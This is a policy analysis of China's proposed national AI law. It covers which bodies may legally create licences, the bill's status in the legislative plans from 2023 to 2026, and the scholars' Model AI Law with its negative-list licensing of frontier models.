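# China's Proposed National AI Law and the Licensing of Frontier Models

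## How China makes laws and licences, and where the AI law stands

China has no single national law on artificial intelligence. Regulators govern AI with general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and a growing set of narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing. By early November 2026 the government had not published a draft.

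Legal scholars have written their own complete draft laws. The best known would require a state licence for AI activities on a published list. This raises the question of whether the licence would cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Chinese firms work close to that level. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have both released open models with around a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to a government spokesman quoted in *NDRC: Will Speed Up the Legislative Process of the AI Law*, a Securities Times report of 31 July 2026.

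How a statutory licence would affect those firms depends on wording that nobody outside the government has seen. But it is already clear who in China has the legal power to create a licence and what stage the bill has reached.

### Laws, regulations and rules

Chinese legislation is ranked, and a text's rank determines what it may contain. The highest rank is laws in the strict sense. Under the *Legislation Law* (2015 text), only the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, and its Standing Committee can make these. Only the full NPC, which meets once a year, can pass the "basic" laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions. The Standing Committee, a much smaller body that meets throughout the year, passes most of the others. When the State Council first listed an AI bill, it planned to submit the bill to the Standing Committee.

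A bill of this kind usually starts in a ministry. The Ministry of Justice reviews the draft, may return it for more work, and tries to settle disagreements between departments. The State Council then submits the bill to the Standing Committee, which normally reads it three times, at separate sessions, before voting. The law on national development plans took that route in 2025. NPC Observer's *Year in Review* recounts that the Standing Committee reviewed it three times and then sent it to the full NPC.

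A more recent bill shows the first step. On 25 August 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, presented a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the Standing Committee on behalf of the State Council (Zhang Cong, *Standing Committee Session Reviews Several Draft Laws and Reports*, People's Daily, 2026). Under the bill, a self-driving car could use public roads only after it had passed a test of whether it follows the traffic rules and had been registered. Chinese legislators are therefore already considering a national law that would require one kind of AI product to pass a test before use.

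The second rank is administrative regulations, which the State Council issues without readings in the legislature. The third is departmental rules, which come from ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that runs the current filing system for AI services.

Nearly all of China's binding rules specifically on AI sit in the third rank. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), an overview for practising lawyers, lists the measures: recommendation algorithms in 2022, deep synthesis and generative AI in 2023, labels for AI-generated content in 2025, and ethics review and humanlike companion services in 2026. The CAC led most of them. The main exception is an article that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. It commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening safety supervision but,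 in Legal 500's reading, creates no detailed duties for firms.

Titles are a poor guide to legal rank. The "Interim Measures" on generative AI are departmental rules, while the "Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services" are a State Council regulation, which is one rank higher.

Some Chinese jurists would like the existing AI rules to have higher legal status. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in Legal Daily's *China Proposes Faster Legislation for the Healthy Development of AI* (2026) that the systems for filing algorithms and assessing their safety should in due course move from departmental rules to a higher level of law, to give them authority and make enforcement effective.

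### Licences, filings and lists

A licence (*xuke*) is permission that somebody must obtain before an activity is lawful. Article 2 of the Standing Committee's *Administrative Licensing Law* (revised 2019) defines licensing as an administrative body allowing a person or firm to carry on a specific activity after examining their application according to law.

A filing (*bei'an*) is registration with a regulator. By law, the firm notifies the regulator of what it is doing and does not need its consent. In practice, a regulator that can send back or delay a filing may hold something close to a power of approval. One of the main disputes in the field is whether the CAC's filing system for AI has come to work this way.

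The Chinese government treats approvals and filings as different in kind. Its *List of Reforms to Business Licences Set at the Central Level* (2021) covers 523 licences and assigns one of four reforms to each: abolishing the approval, replacing it with a filing, accepting a written commitment from the applicant, or keeping the approval but making it quicker. Officials counted the change from an approval to a filing as a loosening.

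In the AI debate, a negative list is a published list of activities that need a licence. Other activities need only a filing, or nothing at all. The term is familiar in China from the lists of industries closed to foreign investors. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a short note by the law firm Akin, describes the scholars' best-known draft as requiring a licence for listed activities and registration for others, with the aim of sparing most of the industry heavy compliance costs.

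Chinese officials can also steer a company by informal means that fit none of these categories, such as summoning its managers, holding a private meeting or giving a verbal instruction. They can thus put pressure on a firm without issuing a published decision under a published rule.

### Who may create a licence

The Standing Committee passed the Administrative Licensing Law in August 2003, when agencies at every level had been inventing new approval requirements. Lester Ross, a lawyer writing as the law took effect, thought it promised "a more limited, efficient and less arbitrary government" (Ross 2004, in *Rethinking Government Approvals*). The law's main tool is a closed list, set out in Articles 14 and 15, of the kinds of document that may create a licence. Article 17 bars any other kind from creating one.

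| Instrument | Who makes it | May it create a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes, where there is no law on the matter |
| Published decision | State Council | Yes, when necessary; a law or regulation must follow promptly unless the licence is temporary |
| Local regulation | Local people's congress | Yes, where there is neither a law nor an administrative regulation, and within limits |
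| Provincial government rule | Provincial government | A temporary licence only, for one year |
| Departmental rule | Ministry or CAC | No |
| Any lesser official document | Any agency | No |

Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 lists departmental rules, so the CAC cannot create a licence through its own rules. Under Article 16, rules may specify how officials apply a licence that a higher text has already created, but they may not add a new licence or attach conditions that conflict with the higher text. Article 17 bars any other normative document from creating a licence, apart from the cases in Articles 14 and 15. One English translation garbles this article so that it seems to exempt "other normative documents" from needing a licence, but the Chinese text is clear.

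In a notice on new licences, the State Council (2013) reminded its ministries that neither their rules nor their lesser official documents could create licences. It also forbade them to introduce a licence under another name, such as a filing, a registration, an annual inspection or a certification. Filing came first in that list, which suggests that using filings this way was common enough to need a ban. The State Council General Office (2018) later repeated the ban for documents below the rank of rules, such as the circulars and opinions that agencies issue in great numbers.

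Local legislatures may have some room to license AI, since Article 15 lets them create licences where no national law or regulation exists. They have been active on AI, and Outlook magazine's *Local Pathfinding in AI Legislation* (2026) presents their work as preparation for future national rules on AI safety. But Article 15 also forbids local licences that stop firms from other regions from doing business in the area, and it bars local licences for qualifications that the state ought to set uniformly. A province could perhaps license some uses of AI on its own territory, but it could not decide whether a company in another province may offer a model it built nationwide.

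A formal, lasting licence for AI models needs either a law or a State Council regulation. The State Council could first create the licence through a published decision, but unless the licence was temporary, it would then have to ask the legislature for a law or write a regulation.

The regulation route deserves more attention than it gets, because it is quicker and needs no vote in the legislature. But the State Council's 2013 notice bars a regulation that implements an existing law from adding a licence if that law already sets out specific means of control and doesn't include one. Opponents could cite this rule against an AI licence based on the Cybersecurity Law. Their objection looks weak if Legal 500 is right that the law's new AI article contains no detailed obligations, since there would then be no specific controls for a regulation to exceed.

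The Licensing Law constrains both routes. Article 12 lists the matters for which a licence may be created. The first, activities that directly affect national security or public safety, could plausibly cover frontier models, and the last covers any other matter that a law or administrative regulation specifies. Under Article 13, a licence need not be created where market competition, industry self-regulation or supervision after the fact would be enough. (The English version is misleading here too, because it turns "need not" into a prohibition.) Article 18 requires whoever creates a licence to specify the authority that will grant it, the conditions, the procedure and the time limits, so a bill that merely announced that powerful models need approval would not meet the requirement.

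Under the stricter 2013 notice, bills should generally not contain new licences. A drafter who wants one must prove that it is lawful, necessary and reasonable, and must explain why standards or existing controls would fail. In its 2025 plan, the State Council still told departments to get the agreement of the offices in charge of approval reform before submitting any draft that touches on licensing. Including a licence in an AI bill therefore means that more officials must be satisfied.

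The notice also affects the negative list. Where a law or regulation provides for a catalogue of licensed products or activities, the State Council must approve the catalogue and every later change to it. Under this rule, the CAC or a new AI agency could propose adding a class of models to the list but could not add it alone. That would protect developers from sudden additions, but it would also slow the state's response if a dangerous capability emerged between revisions.

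### What a place in a legislative plan is worth

The State Council and the Standing Committee each publish a legislative plan every year. Foreign reports on the AI law have often wrongly treated every item in these plans as an equally firm commitment.

The State Council's plan has two tiers of bills. The first is a numbered list of bills the Council intends to submit that year (*ni tiqing*), each with the agency responsible for the draft. The second is a long sentence listing bills the Council is preparing to submit (*yubei tiqing*), without agencies or dates. The body of the plan mentions some subjects only in a general phrase, and a final section allows for anything else the Communist Party's leadership or the State Council may assign.

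The Standing Committee's yearly legislative plan groups bills by stage. The 2026 plan lists 15 bills for continued review, 19 for a first review, and a group of preparatory projects, according to GMT8 Press (2026), which reported a briefing by a legislative official. The yearly plans fall under a five-year plan. The current one, for the term that ends in 2028, ranks projects in three categories by descending priority or readiness, with 79 in the first and 51 in the second (NPC Observer, 2023).

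These plans don't bind anyone to a date, and a bill's tier only loosely predicts its progress. The State Council's 2023 plan named 34 bills, including the AI law, in its sentence on bills in preparation. By the 2025 plan, ten of them had moved up to the numbered list, counting a few with changed titles, thirteen were still in preparation, and eleven were in neither tier. Some of those eleven were missing because they had already moved ahead, such as the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which had been due for submission in 2024.

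Bills can stay on the list for years, or leave it and return. The traffic safety revision that He Rong presented in August 2026 was listed as in preparation in 2023, alongside the AI law, and took more than three years to reach the legislature. A telecommunications law was in preparation in both 2023 and 2026. A pharmacists' law was in preparation in 2023, absent in 2025 and back in 2026. Even a numbered place on the list guarantees little, since the social assistance bill had one in 2023 and again in 2025. A delay of a few years for an AI law is therefore ordinary, and its disappearance from the list may not be permanent.

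### The AI law in the plans, 2023 to 2026

The State Council released its 2023 plan on 6 June 2023 (State Council announcement, 2023). Its project list (2023) places the "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" twenty-fifth among the bills in preparation, and the draft is not one of the 17 numbered bills. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) correctly described this as the preparation of a draft. On the same day, *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the draft would go to the Standing Committee in 2023, which did not happen.

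The 2024 plan, released on 9 May, listed 21 bills for submission, and the AI law was again not among them. Wininger (2024), in *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, wrote that the AI bill and a revision of the Trademark Law "are prepared to be submitted". The Chinese category covers bills at an earlier stage, still being prepared, although the English could suggest finished drafts. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called the AI law a "preparatory project". Akin nonetheless told clients in a note that the State Council would submit the draft in 2024. The State Council had not promised to submit the law in either year, though anyone who relied on Global Times in 2023 and Akin in 2024 would have thought it had.

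The State Council General Office (2025) dropped the AI law from both lists of bills in the plan it circulated, dated 4 May 2025, which has 16 numbered bills and 25 in preparation. The only remaining reference is a short sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, under which the State Council would "advance legislative work for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The trademark bill, which was in the same tier as the AI law in 2024, rose to number 12 among the numbered bills.

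The new phrase was vaguer. "Legislative work" can lead to a law, a regulation or a batch of departmental rules, and only a law or a regulation could create a licensing requirement. In the same plan, the State Council used almost identical wording for investment abroad, promising to "advance" legislation on it. The 2026 plan then listed a State Council regulation on the subject as a numbered item. One case proves little about AI, but it shows that such wording need not lead to a statute.

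AI legislation featured in the 2025 and 2026 work plans of China's legislature, the NPC, according to Legal 500. The NPC's special committees respond to bills that individual delegates propose. Their reports at the end of 2025 contained no meaningful news about the AI law, according to Changhao Wei, who runs NPC Observer (Wei, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*).

In March 2026, during the NPC's annual meeting, He Rong told reporters that the government would speed up research on legislation in AI and other fields that year. In its work report of 9 March, the Standing Committee similarly said it would "strengthen research" on AI legislation, in the words of China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). For other subjects, including state-owned assets and financial stability, it undertook to move ahead with making laws,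 which is a later stage than research.

Both plans for 2026 came out on 11 May, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) confirms. In the preface to its plan, the State Council undertook to improve the governance of AI and to "speed up comprehensive legislation" for the technology's healthy development. It also promised better laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. This language was stronger than the previous year's, which had used "advance" and "legislative work", and "comprehensive legislation" sounds much more like a single statute.

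The project list does not match the preface. The full translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 numbered bills, from a financial law to a revision of the Customs Law, and none is an AI law. The 28 bills in preparation, which include bills on blood donation and detention centres, do not include one either.

The regulations in the plan matter as much, because a regulation could also create a licence. The State Council's plan has 24 numbered regulations, and again none is explicitly about AI. The closest to AI is a revision of the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, which the CAC is drafting with two ministries. The Measures rank high enough to create a licence for online AI services, though nothing in the plan suggests that the drafters intend one. The plan's final, catch-all section covers urgent projects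 for "new productive forces", an official phrase that includes AI, so an unexpected AI bill would not contradict the plan.

The Standing Committee's plan (2026) is slightly more concrete, because it mentions drafting as well as the "research" mentioned in March. The committee's leaders approved the plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026. For projects on the healthy development of AI, "the relevant parties" are to press on with research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review "as circumstances allow". The plan does not specify who is drafting or what they are drafting. In the interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng placed this work among the preparatory projects, the lowest of the plan's groups.

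A bill can drop off the State Council's list because it has moved on to the legislature. This happened to the trademark revision, which was missing from the State Council's 2026 list but was in the Standing Committee's plan. China IP Law Update corrected its first report after Wei pointed this out. The Standing Committee's plan also shows that the AI law had not moved on in this way, since the committee was still waiting for a draft.

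### Statements since the summer of 2026

The most direct official statement since then has come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central economic planning agency. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that the commission "will speed up the legislative process of the AI law", Securities Times reported. His statement brought the law back into official speech by name, more than a year after it had disappeared from the State Council's list. He mentioned it as part of balancing development with safety, at the end of a passage on innovation, applications and the growth of AI companies.

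On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, spoke of accelerating "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation that would serve as the main framework for the country's AI rules. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), which reported the remarks the next day, added that China still had no unified national AI statute. Wang's word for "basic" means foundational and differs from the term for the "basic laws" that only the full NPC may pass, so it does not imply that the legislation would move to the full NPC.

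Wang also said that the government would first sum up its experience of governing AI, and would meanwhile improve the separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses. In the official account, a general statute and narrow rules are advancing together, though only the narrow rules exist so far. Chinese lawyers debate why the narrow rules came first.

Neither NDRC official gave a date or mentioned licences, and no official draft had followed by early November. Even if the State Council submitted a bill before the end of 2026, the usual three readings, at sessions about two months apart, would push the final vote into 2027. The present legislature's term ends in 2028.

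## The case for licensing: the Model AI Law

The most detailed public design for a Chinese AI licence is in the Model AI Law, a complete draft statute written by scholars. A team led by Zhou Hui published it on 15 August 2023, ten weeks after the State Council first listed an AI law. Zhou is deputy head of the office for network and information law at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy. Version 1.1 dates from 7 September 2023 and version 2.0 from 16 April 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. Legal Daily reported that the team released version 3.0 at a conference on 29 March 2025. No later version seems to have appeared.

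None of the versions has legal effect. However, the 2.0 team included government advisers on AI legislation, and its members came from 20 academies and universities and one company, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

Legislators may still ignore the text, as Graham Webster noted when he introduced DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum of comments on version 1.0 hosted by Stanford University. He recalled that a government office had asked scholars to work on a personal information law. They finished a draft in 2005, but the project stalled for years, and little of their draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Wang and colleagues cite the same law as an example of experts shaping Chinese legislation. Both accounts can be true, because scholars can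 influence a law long after their draft is out of date.

### Why the authors want a list

In May 2024 Zhou Hui explained the design in *AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility*, a symposium in a Beihang University journal. He argued, in part, that China's existing AI rules rank low in the legal hierarchy, which limits both their scope and the tools they can use. Licensing is the obvious tool they lack. He wants a statute that sets general safety duties and makes special provision for high-risk AI and for the development of foundation models, the large models on which many applications are built.

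The drafters were wary of grading all AI by risk. The technology changes quickly, and they feared that unclear grading standards would disrupt firms' expectations and raise compliance costs. They chose a simpler system in which the regulator checks listed activities in advance and supervises all others afterward, if at all.

With a list, the state grades the risk, and a firm checks whether its product is listed instead of assessing the risk itself. Wang Jun, another of the drafters, said in 2023 that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment", a remark the writer Johanna Costigan quoted in the DigiChina forum. That benefit depends on precise entries. If the list named only "AI with a major influence on society", firms would again have to guess whether their products were covered.

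The drafters also wanted a single regulator, so the draft names one national AI authority. Zhou Hui explained this choice with the Chinese phrase "nine dragons governing the water", which describes several agencies claiming authority over the same subject. He presented the licence partly as a way to deregulate, arguing that strict control over a few activities would make it safe to relax control over the others.

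### What goes on the list

DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) contains the Chinese text and an English translation organised by Concordia AI, an AI safety group. The article numbers below refer to version 1.0.

Under Article 23, the national AI authority takes the lead in writing the list and updates it periodically. It must consider how important the AI is to economic and social development. It must also consider how much it would harm national security, the public interest, the economic order, or the rights of people and organisations if somebody attacked, altered or destroyed the AI, or illegally obtained or used it.

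Article 23 sets no threshold for computing power, capability or number of users. Its test of harm focuses on attack and misuse, so a model that caused damage by malfunctioning or by acting outside its operator's control would not clearly meet it, even though Article 4 requires that people can always supervise and control AI. The authority would still have wide discretion, because any leading model is economically important and could do harm if misused.

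The authority must publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect (Article 73). It must also publish later revisions promptly, but the draft sets no grace period for them. On the plain wording, if the authority added an existing service to the list, the company running it would be operating without a licence from that day. The draft does not require public consultation on the list.

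The State Council's 2013 notice requires the council's approval for any such catalogue, but Article 23 does not mention this requirement. Unless the final statute waived it, "taking the lead" would mean drafting the catalogue for the State Council to approve.

### Applying for the licence

Article 24 requires a licence before anyone researches, develops or provides a listed product or service, so a laboratory would need permission to build a listed system even if it never intended to release it. Article 71's definition of developers covers those who design algorithms, label training data, and train, optimise and test models.

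Two commentators in the DigiChina forum described this rule differently. Costigan called the listed services off-limits, although they would be lawful with a licence. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, mentioned only the need for a licence before a service reaches the market, but Article 24 would require one from the start of research and development.

Article 25 requires the applicant to be a legal person established in China and its head to be a Chinese citizen. A foreign developer could not apply in its own name, but a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese head could. The applicant must have full-time specialists in quality, safety, human supervision and compliance. (The English translation omits "full-time" and the qualification that the staff should be in proportion to the risk.) It also needs working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review, technical safeguards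 that keep the AI safe and controllable, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funds.

These conditions mostly concern the organisation. No article sets a test that the model itself must pass, whereas the traffic safety bill sets one for self-driving cars. The closest equivalent is the safety assessment report that Article 26 requires in the application, alongside proof of the applicant's status, its staff's qualifications, a catalogue of technical documents and a summary of logs from its technical safeguards. The draft does not specify what assessment result would justify a refusal. A regulator could do so through technical standards, which Article 51 lets it organise, but how strict the licensing is would then depend on documents that rank well below the statute.

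The authority has 10 working days for a preliminary review and may ask for missing material. If the applicant doesn't supply it and has no good reason, the application counts as withdrawn. The authority must decide on a complete application within 45 days, which its head can extend by 10 days. In the Chinese text, the periods for the preliminary review and the decision both run from the day the authority accepts the application, so a decision should take 55 days at most. The authority must give written reasons for a refusal (Article 27).

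If the authorities miss a deadline, the application is not automatically approved. The draft's only remedy is a general provision that lets a higher body order a state organ to correct its failings and discipline the officials responsible (Article 70).

### Keeping and losing it

Each licence states how long it lasts and what it covers, but the draft sets no standard term. Holders may apply for renewal six months before expiry. They must apply again if they go beyond the licence's scope, or if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the AI's risks (Article 29). Having to reapply could be the most demanding part of the system for a company that updates its models every few weeks. The draft does not specify who decides whether an update has changed the risks, or how large the change must be. A firm that read the rule cautiously would reapply for each significant upgrade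 and wait up to 55 days each time.

Licence holders also have other duties. Developers must keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and assess safety during development (Article 42). Providers have similar duties and must ensure that a person can step in or take over at any moment while the AI is operating autonomously (Article 50). They must display the licence number prominently on the product, and anyone with doubts about a listed activity can ask the authority for an explanation (Articles 30 and 32). The draft does not require the authority to publish its decisions or its reasons, so outsiders would see that a product had a licence but not why it was granted.

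The authority can withdraw a licence in two steps. If a holder breaks the law and suffers a major safety incident, or repeated incidents or penalties, the authority may suspend the licence and set a deadline for corrections. It may then revoke the licence if the holder misses the deadline, or if another incident or penalty follows the suspension (Article 28). Both powers are discretionary. Under this article, a single catastrophic incident would permit suspension but not immediate revocation.

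Anyone who develops or provides listed AI without a licence, or beyond the licence's scope, must stop if the authority orders it and faces a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 63). This is a severe penalty for a large technology group. But the article sets no fixed minimum or alternative sum, so a new laboratory with no revenue in the previous year would pay no fine, and the order to stop would be the only real sanction.

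The general penalty clause, Article 61, is tougher in some respects. For serious breaches, it allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue, and up to 1 million yuan for the managers responsible. But it covers only Articles 34 to 51, and the licensing requirement is in Article 24. On a literal reading, managers could be fined personally if a licensed firm seriously neglected its documentation, but not if a firm never applied for a licence.

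This looks like a drafting error. Article 63 refers to a breach of Article 32, on requests for explanation, but evidently should refer to Article 24. Article 61 covers the article on the regulator's own responsibilities but omits Article 33, on safety testing before release. The cross-references probably date from an earlier numbering, and an official drafter would have to correct them.

The draft also lets some violators avoid punishment. Under Article 69, if a violator's compliance programme passes an evaluation, the authority treats the breach as minor and imposes no administrative penalties. Article 55 has the authority publish a list of small violations that it will not punish.

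### Filing for unlisted AI

AI providers outside the list must file with the regulator within 10 working days of starting to offer a product or service (Article 44). They submit contact details, the product's name and area of use, the types of algorithm in it, a safety self-assessment, and the information proposed for publication. If the papers are complete, the regulator must register them within 30 working days, issue a number and publish it (Article 45).

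This is filing in the strict sense. The company launches its product first and notifies the regulator afterwards. The regulator checks whether the papers are complete but does not judge whether the product is good enough, and it has no stated power to refuse a complete filing. Article 64 lets it cancel a filing that a provider obtained by concealing information or submitting false material, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases. A regulator could not easily use this procedure as a disguised form of approval.

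The duty falls on providers, so a laboratory that only develops unlisted AI has nothing to file. Unlisted providers must still test for safety before release, manage risks throughout the product's life, and audit their data, models and outputs at least every two years (Articles 33, 38 and 46). The licence adds to these substantial duties, which apply to everyone.

### The national AI authority

Version 1.0 calls the proposed regulator the National AI Office (Article 12). It alone would grant licences. Its other tasks, under Article 51, include writing AI rules and organising standards, monitoring and auditing the technology, running warning and emergency response systems, handling complaints, and investigating illegal activity. Provinces and larger cities would have their own AI departments.

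Article 12 makes the office responsible for AI "development and management", so it would both promote AI and control it. This dual role could make the office reluctant to refuse a licence to a national champion, but could equally make it better informed than a regulator that dealt with firms only when something went wrong.

The office would also have powers that do not depend on the licence. When it found a significant risk or a safety incident, it could summon a developer or provider to a meeting and require it to fix the problem, explain itself, or hire outside auditors (Article 54). After such a meeting, even a firm with a valid licence could have to suspend its work if the office believed the activity might cause harm. The article would give the informal summons a basis in statute, subject to "the scope of authority and procedures" in other regulations.

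The draft gives companies a single authority for licences, but they would still face other checks. AI that may affect national security must pass a security review, and the result is final (Article 52). Developers and providers must also undergo safety assessments and ethics reviews under "relevant national regulations" (Articles 39 and 40), which means rules that other agencies have written and may continue to administer.

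The law would also apply to AI activity abroad that may affect China's security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations there, and the foreign firms involved would have to set up an office or appoint a representative in China (Articles 2 and 41). Article 59 would let the authority put foreign organisations whose AI work harms China on a "negative list" and restrict or ban their activity in the country. This blacklist of organisations is separate from the licensing list, although the drafters used the same term for both.

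### Duties for foundation models

Article 43 applies to developers of all foundation models, whether or not the authority has listed them. A foundation model is not automatically on the negative list, so under version 1.0 it could be subject to special supervision without needing a licence. The draft does not define "foundation model".

Foundation-model developers must set up systems for managing security risks, models and data. They must write rules for using the model that spell out the duties of businesses building on it, and they must help those businesses meet them. They must not abuse a dominant market position. If another developer or provider seriously breaks the law, they must take measures such as cutting off service. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, saw these duties as recognition that foundation-model companies act as gatekeepers for the rest of the industry.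 He thought the division of labour was clearer than in the existing generative AI rules, which treat upstream and downstream companies alike as service providers.

The duty to cut off service works for a model that its developer hosts, but not for an open model that other people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot switch off their copies.

Developers must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development, and must publish a social responsibility report every year. The Chinese text makes the developer responsible for the report, although Jason Zhou of Concordia AI attributed it to the outside body. The body would have little independence, because the developer creates it and the article does not specify who appoints the members, what they may inspect, or whether they can stop a project. Annual reports would give the public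 some information, but the article has no rules on their content. As written, these provisions would add oversight inside the company but not an outside check on a dangerous model before release.

Jason Zhou nevertheless saw the article, together with the draft's rules on human control, as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were converging on the risks of frontier AI. The text supports only a modest version of this claim, because the duty to let people take over an autonomous system applies only to providers of listed AI, and the duties in Article 43 apply equally to ordinary foundation models and the most advanced ones.

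### What the critics said in 2023

DigiChina published its forum eight days after Version 1.0 was released. The most basic complaint was that the draft did not make clear what would need a licence. Jason Zhou called it hazy on this point because it did not explain how officials would develop the licensing list or how the list would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. He thought the balance between innovation and safety would depend on exactly what the list contained. Mingli Shi warned that a long, broad or vague list could hold back the technology, which the drafters had designed the list to avoid.

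Dorwart focused on how the Model AI Law would overlap with existing rules and burden companies. Companies could fold some of the new duties, such as impact assessments and training logs, into the compliance programmes they already ran under data protection law. Other duties would be harder to reconcile. The personal information law divides responsibility between companies that decide how to use data and those that process it for them, while the Model AI Law divides it among developers, providers and users, so commercial contracts would have to allocate liability under both schemes. A single product might also need several filings and security assessments.

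Evidence from Chinese companies later supported him. In the symposium to which Zhou Hui contributed, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported that firms generally had trouble working out how assessments of large models related to ethics reviews under the existing rules, and that the two partly overlapped. Adding a licence without consolidating these requirements would make the problem worse. Cheng recommended that an AI law set up a single system of assessment and review.

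Shi and Chen both doubted that a new agency would end the turf battles. Shi pointed out that the personal information law gives the CAC a coordinating role, yet supervision remained split among the CAC, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and various sector regulators. She argued that a new AI office would need concrete powers of investigation and enforcement, and that the law would also have to limit what the existing agencies could do. Version 1.0 partly meets the first condition, since the office can investigate, fine and suspend. It does not limit the existing agencies, because Article 12 only requires the other departments to cooperate. Chen asked what new harms AI creates that existing laws and agencies cannot deal with, and thought the limits of a dedicated regulator's power would depend on the answer.

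Chen also objected that the draft made no separate provision for open-source models. Their developers may be researchers who cannot afford ongoing compliance work, and the models put competitive pressure on dominant companies that keep their best systems closed.

### From 1.0 to 3.0

Version 1.0 required every provider of unlisted AI to file, and version 2.0 eased that burden. As Zhou Hui described the revised scheme, only providers whose services reach a certain number of users have to file, and organisations that only carry out research and development are exempt. Article 44 already implied the research exemption, but the user threshold reduced the number of providers that had to file. This matched the drafters' aim of keeping official attention on a limited number of activities. Even without a general duty for all AI providers to file, Wang and colleagues counted 2,579 entries in the CAC's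 existing algorithm registers by August 2024.

Research, development and provision on the negative list still require a licence, a requirement that Zhou Hui continued to describe as supervision in advance. A user threshold does not help a developer whose product is listed, because the licence is required before the product has any users.

In version 2.0, the team addressed the gap on open source that Chen had noticed. It proposed compliance guidelines for open-source projects, encouragement for open-source foundations and communities, and government purchasing of open-source products that meet national standards. People who provide AI free and as open source could have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) put this part of the revision in its headline. But Zhou Hui's account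 includes no exemption from licensing for open-source models. If the authority listed a class of models, an open one in that class would apparently still need a licence, and the relief would apply only to its developer's liability.

Other additions in version 2.0 did not change the scope of the licensing requirement. The AI authority would set up an expert ethics committee to study problems and guide reviews, and state bodies and platform operators would have duties of their own. Companies that invested in safety would qualify for tax credits. Certain cities could become special AI zones with more freedom to govern the technology, as long as national law remained uniform, though Zhou Hui did not suggest that they could waive the licence. The draft also proposed wider rights to use copyrighted material and personal data for training.

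Version 3.0 also keeps the negative list, the licence and the register, to judge by the summary from Zhou, Cao and colleagues in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, whose multilingual edition came out in June 2025. The main legal change is a new "safe harbour" rule, which protects generative AI providers from some liability where it is uncertain who or what caused the harm. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes an updated version of the proposal, apparently this one, as strengthening the protection for infringement claims and clarifying when developers of open-source foundation models may train on copyrighted material. Small and medium-sized firms would get tax incentives and access to third-party evaluation, which might make a licence application cheaper but would not exempt them from applying.

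Version 3.0 also added whistleblower protections, which could matter for licensing. The authority relies largely on what applicants submit about their internal systems, and an employee may be the only person able to reveal that a safety report is false.

Another new mechanism would have officials assess whether new and existing legal instruments still suit the state of AI and its risks. This is the closest the team has come to addressing overlap, because an assessment could reveal duplicate reviews and lead to their removal. If officials also assessed the negative list, they could lengthen or shorten it. The summary does not indicate which the drafters expect.

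Across three versions, the team has relaxed filing and softened liability but kept the licence unchanged. There is still no public answer to the commentators' first question, which was what the list would contain. The drafters can reasonably argue that a statute takes years to pass and is hard to amend, and that a list of dangerous systems written in 2023 would already look dated. But they could have put firmer criteria in the statute and left only the entries to the regulator. In a 2025 article on how an AI negative list would work, Zhang Xinyu of the Beijing Institute of Technology treated the conflict between uncertain risks and predictable law as one of the main legal problems that AI creates. The Model AI Law leaves most of that conflict for the regulator to settle when it writes the list.

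Some members of the team do not think China should rush to a single statute. Wang and his four co-authors, who all appear among the drafters of version 3.0, recommend a phased approach. Courts and agencies would first issue guidance on how existing law applies to AI. Local governments would run pilot programmes to test ideas, and small, targeted laws would address urgent problems while a comprehensive law develops gradually.

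## The case for a lighter statute: the Scholars' Draft and the Zhejiang University draft

Other Chinese legal scholars also want a national AI law, because the present rules are disorderly, but would not base it on prior permission. Wang Yi (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *Restructuring the Purpose of AI Legislation* that provisions scattered across many laws leave some problems without a rule and subject others to duplicate supervision. Wang proposes a dedicated AI law, whereas Zhi Zhenfeng, in Legal Daily, wants legislators to write more narrow rules first.

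The best-known draft of a lighter statute is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), known as the Scholars' Draft. Seven scholars from seven universities and research institutes released it on 16 March 2024. According to Global Times, scholars put forward two or three drafts before an important law passes, so a rival to the Model AI Law was not unusual.

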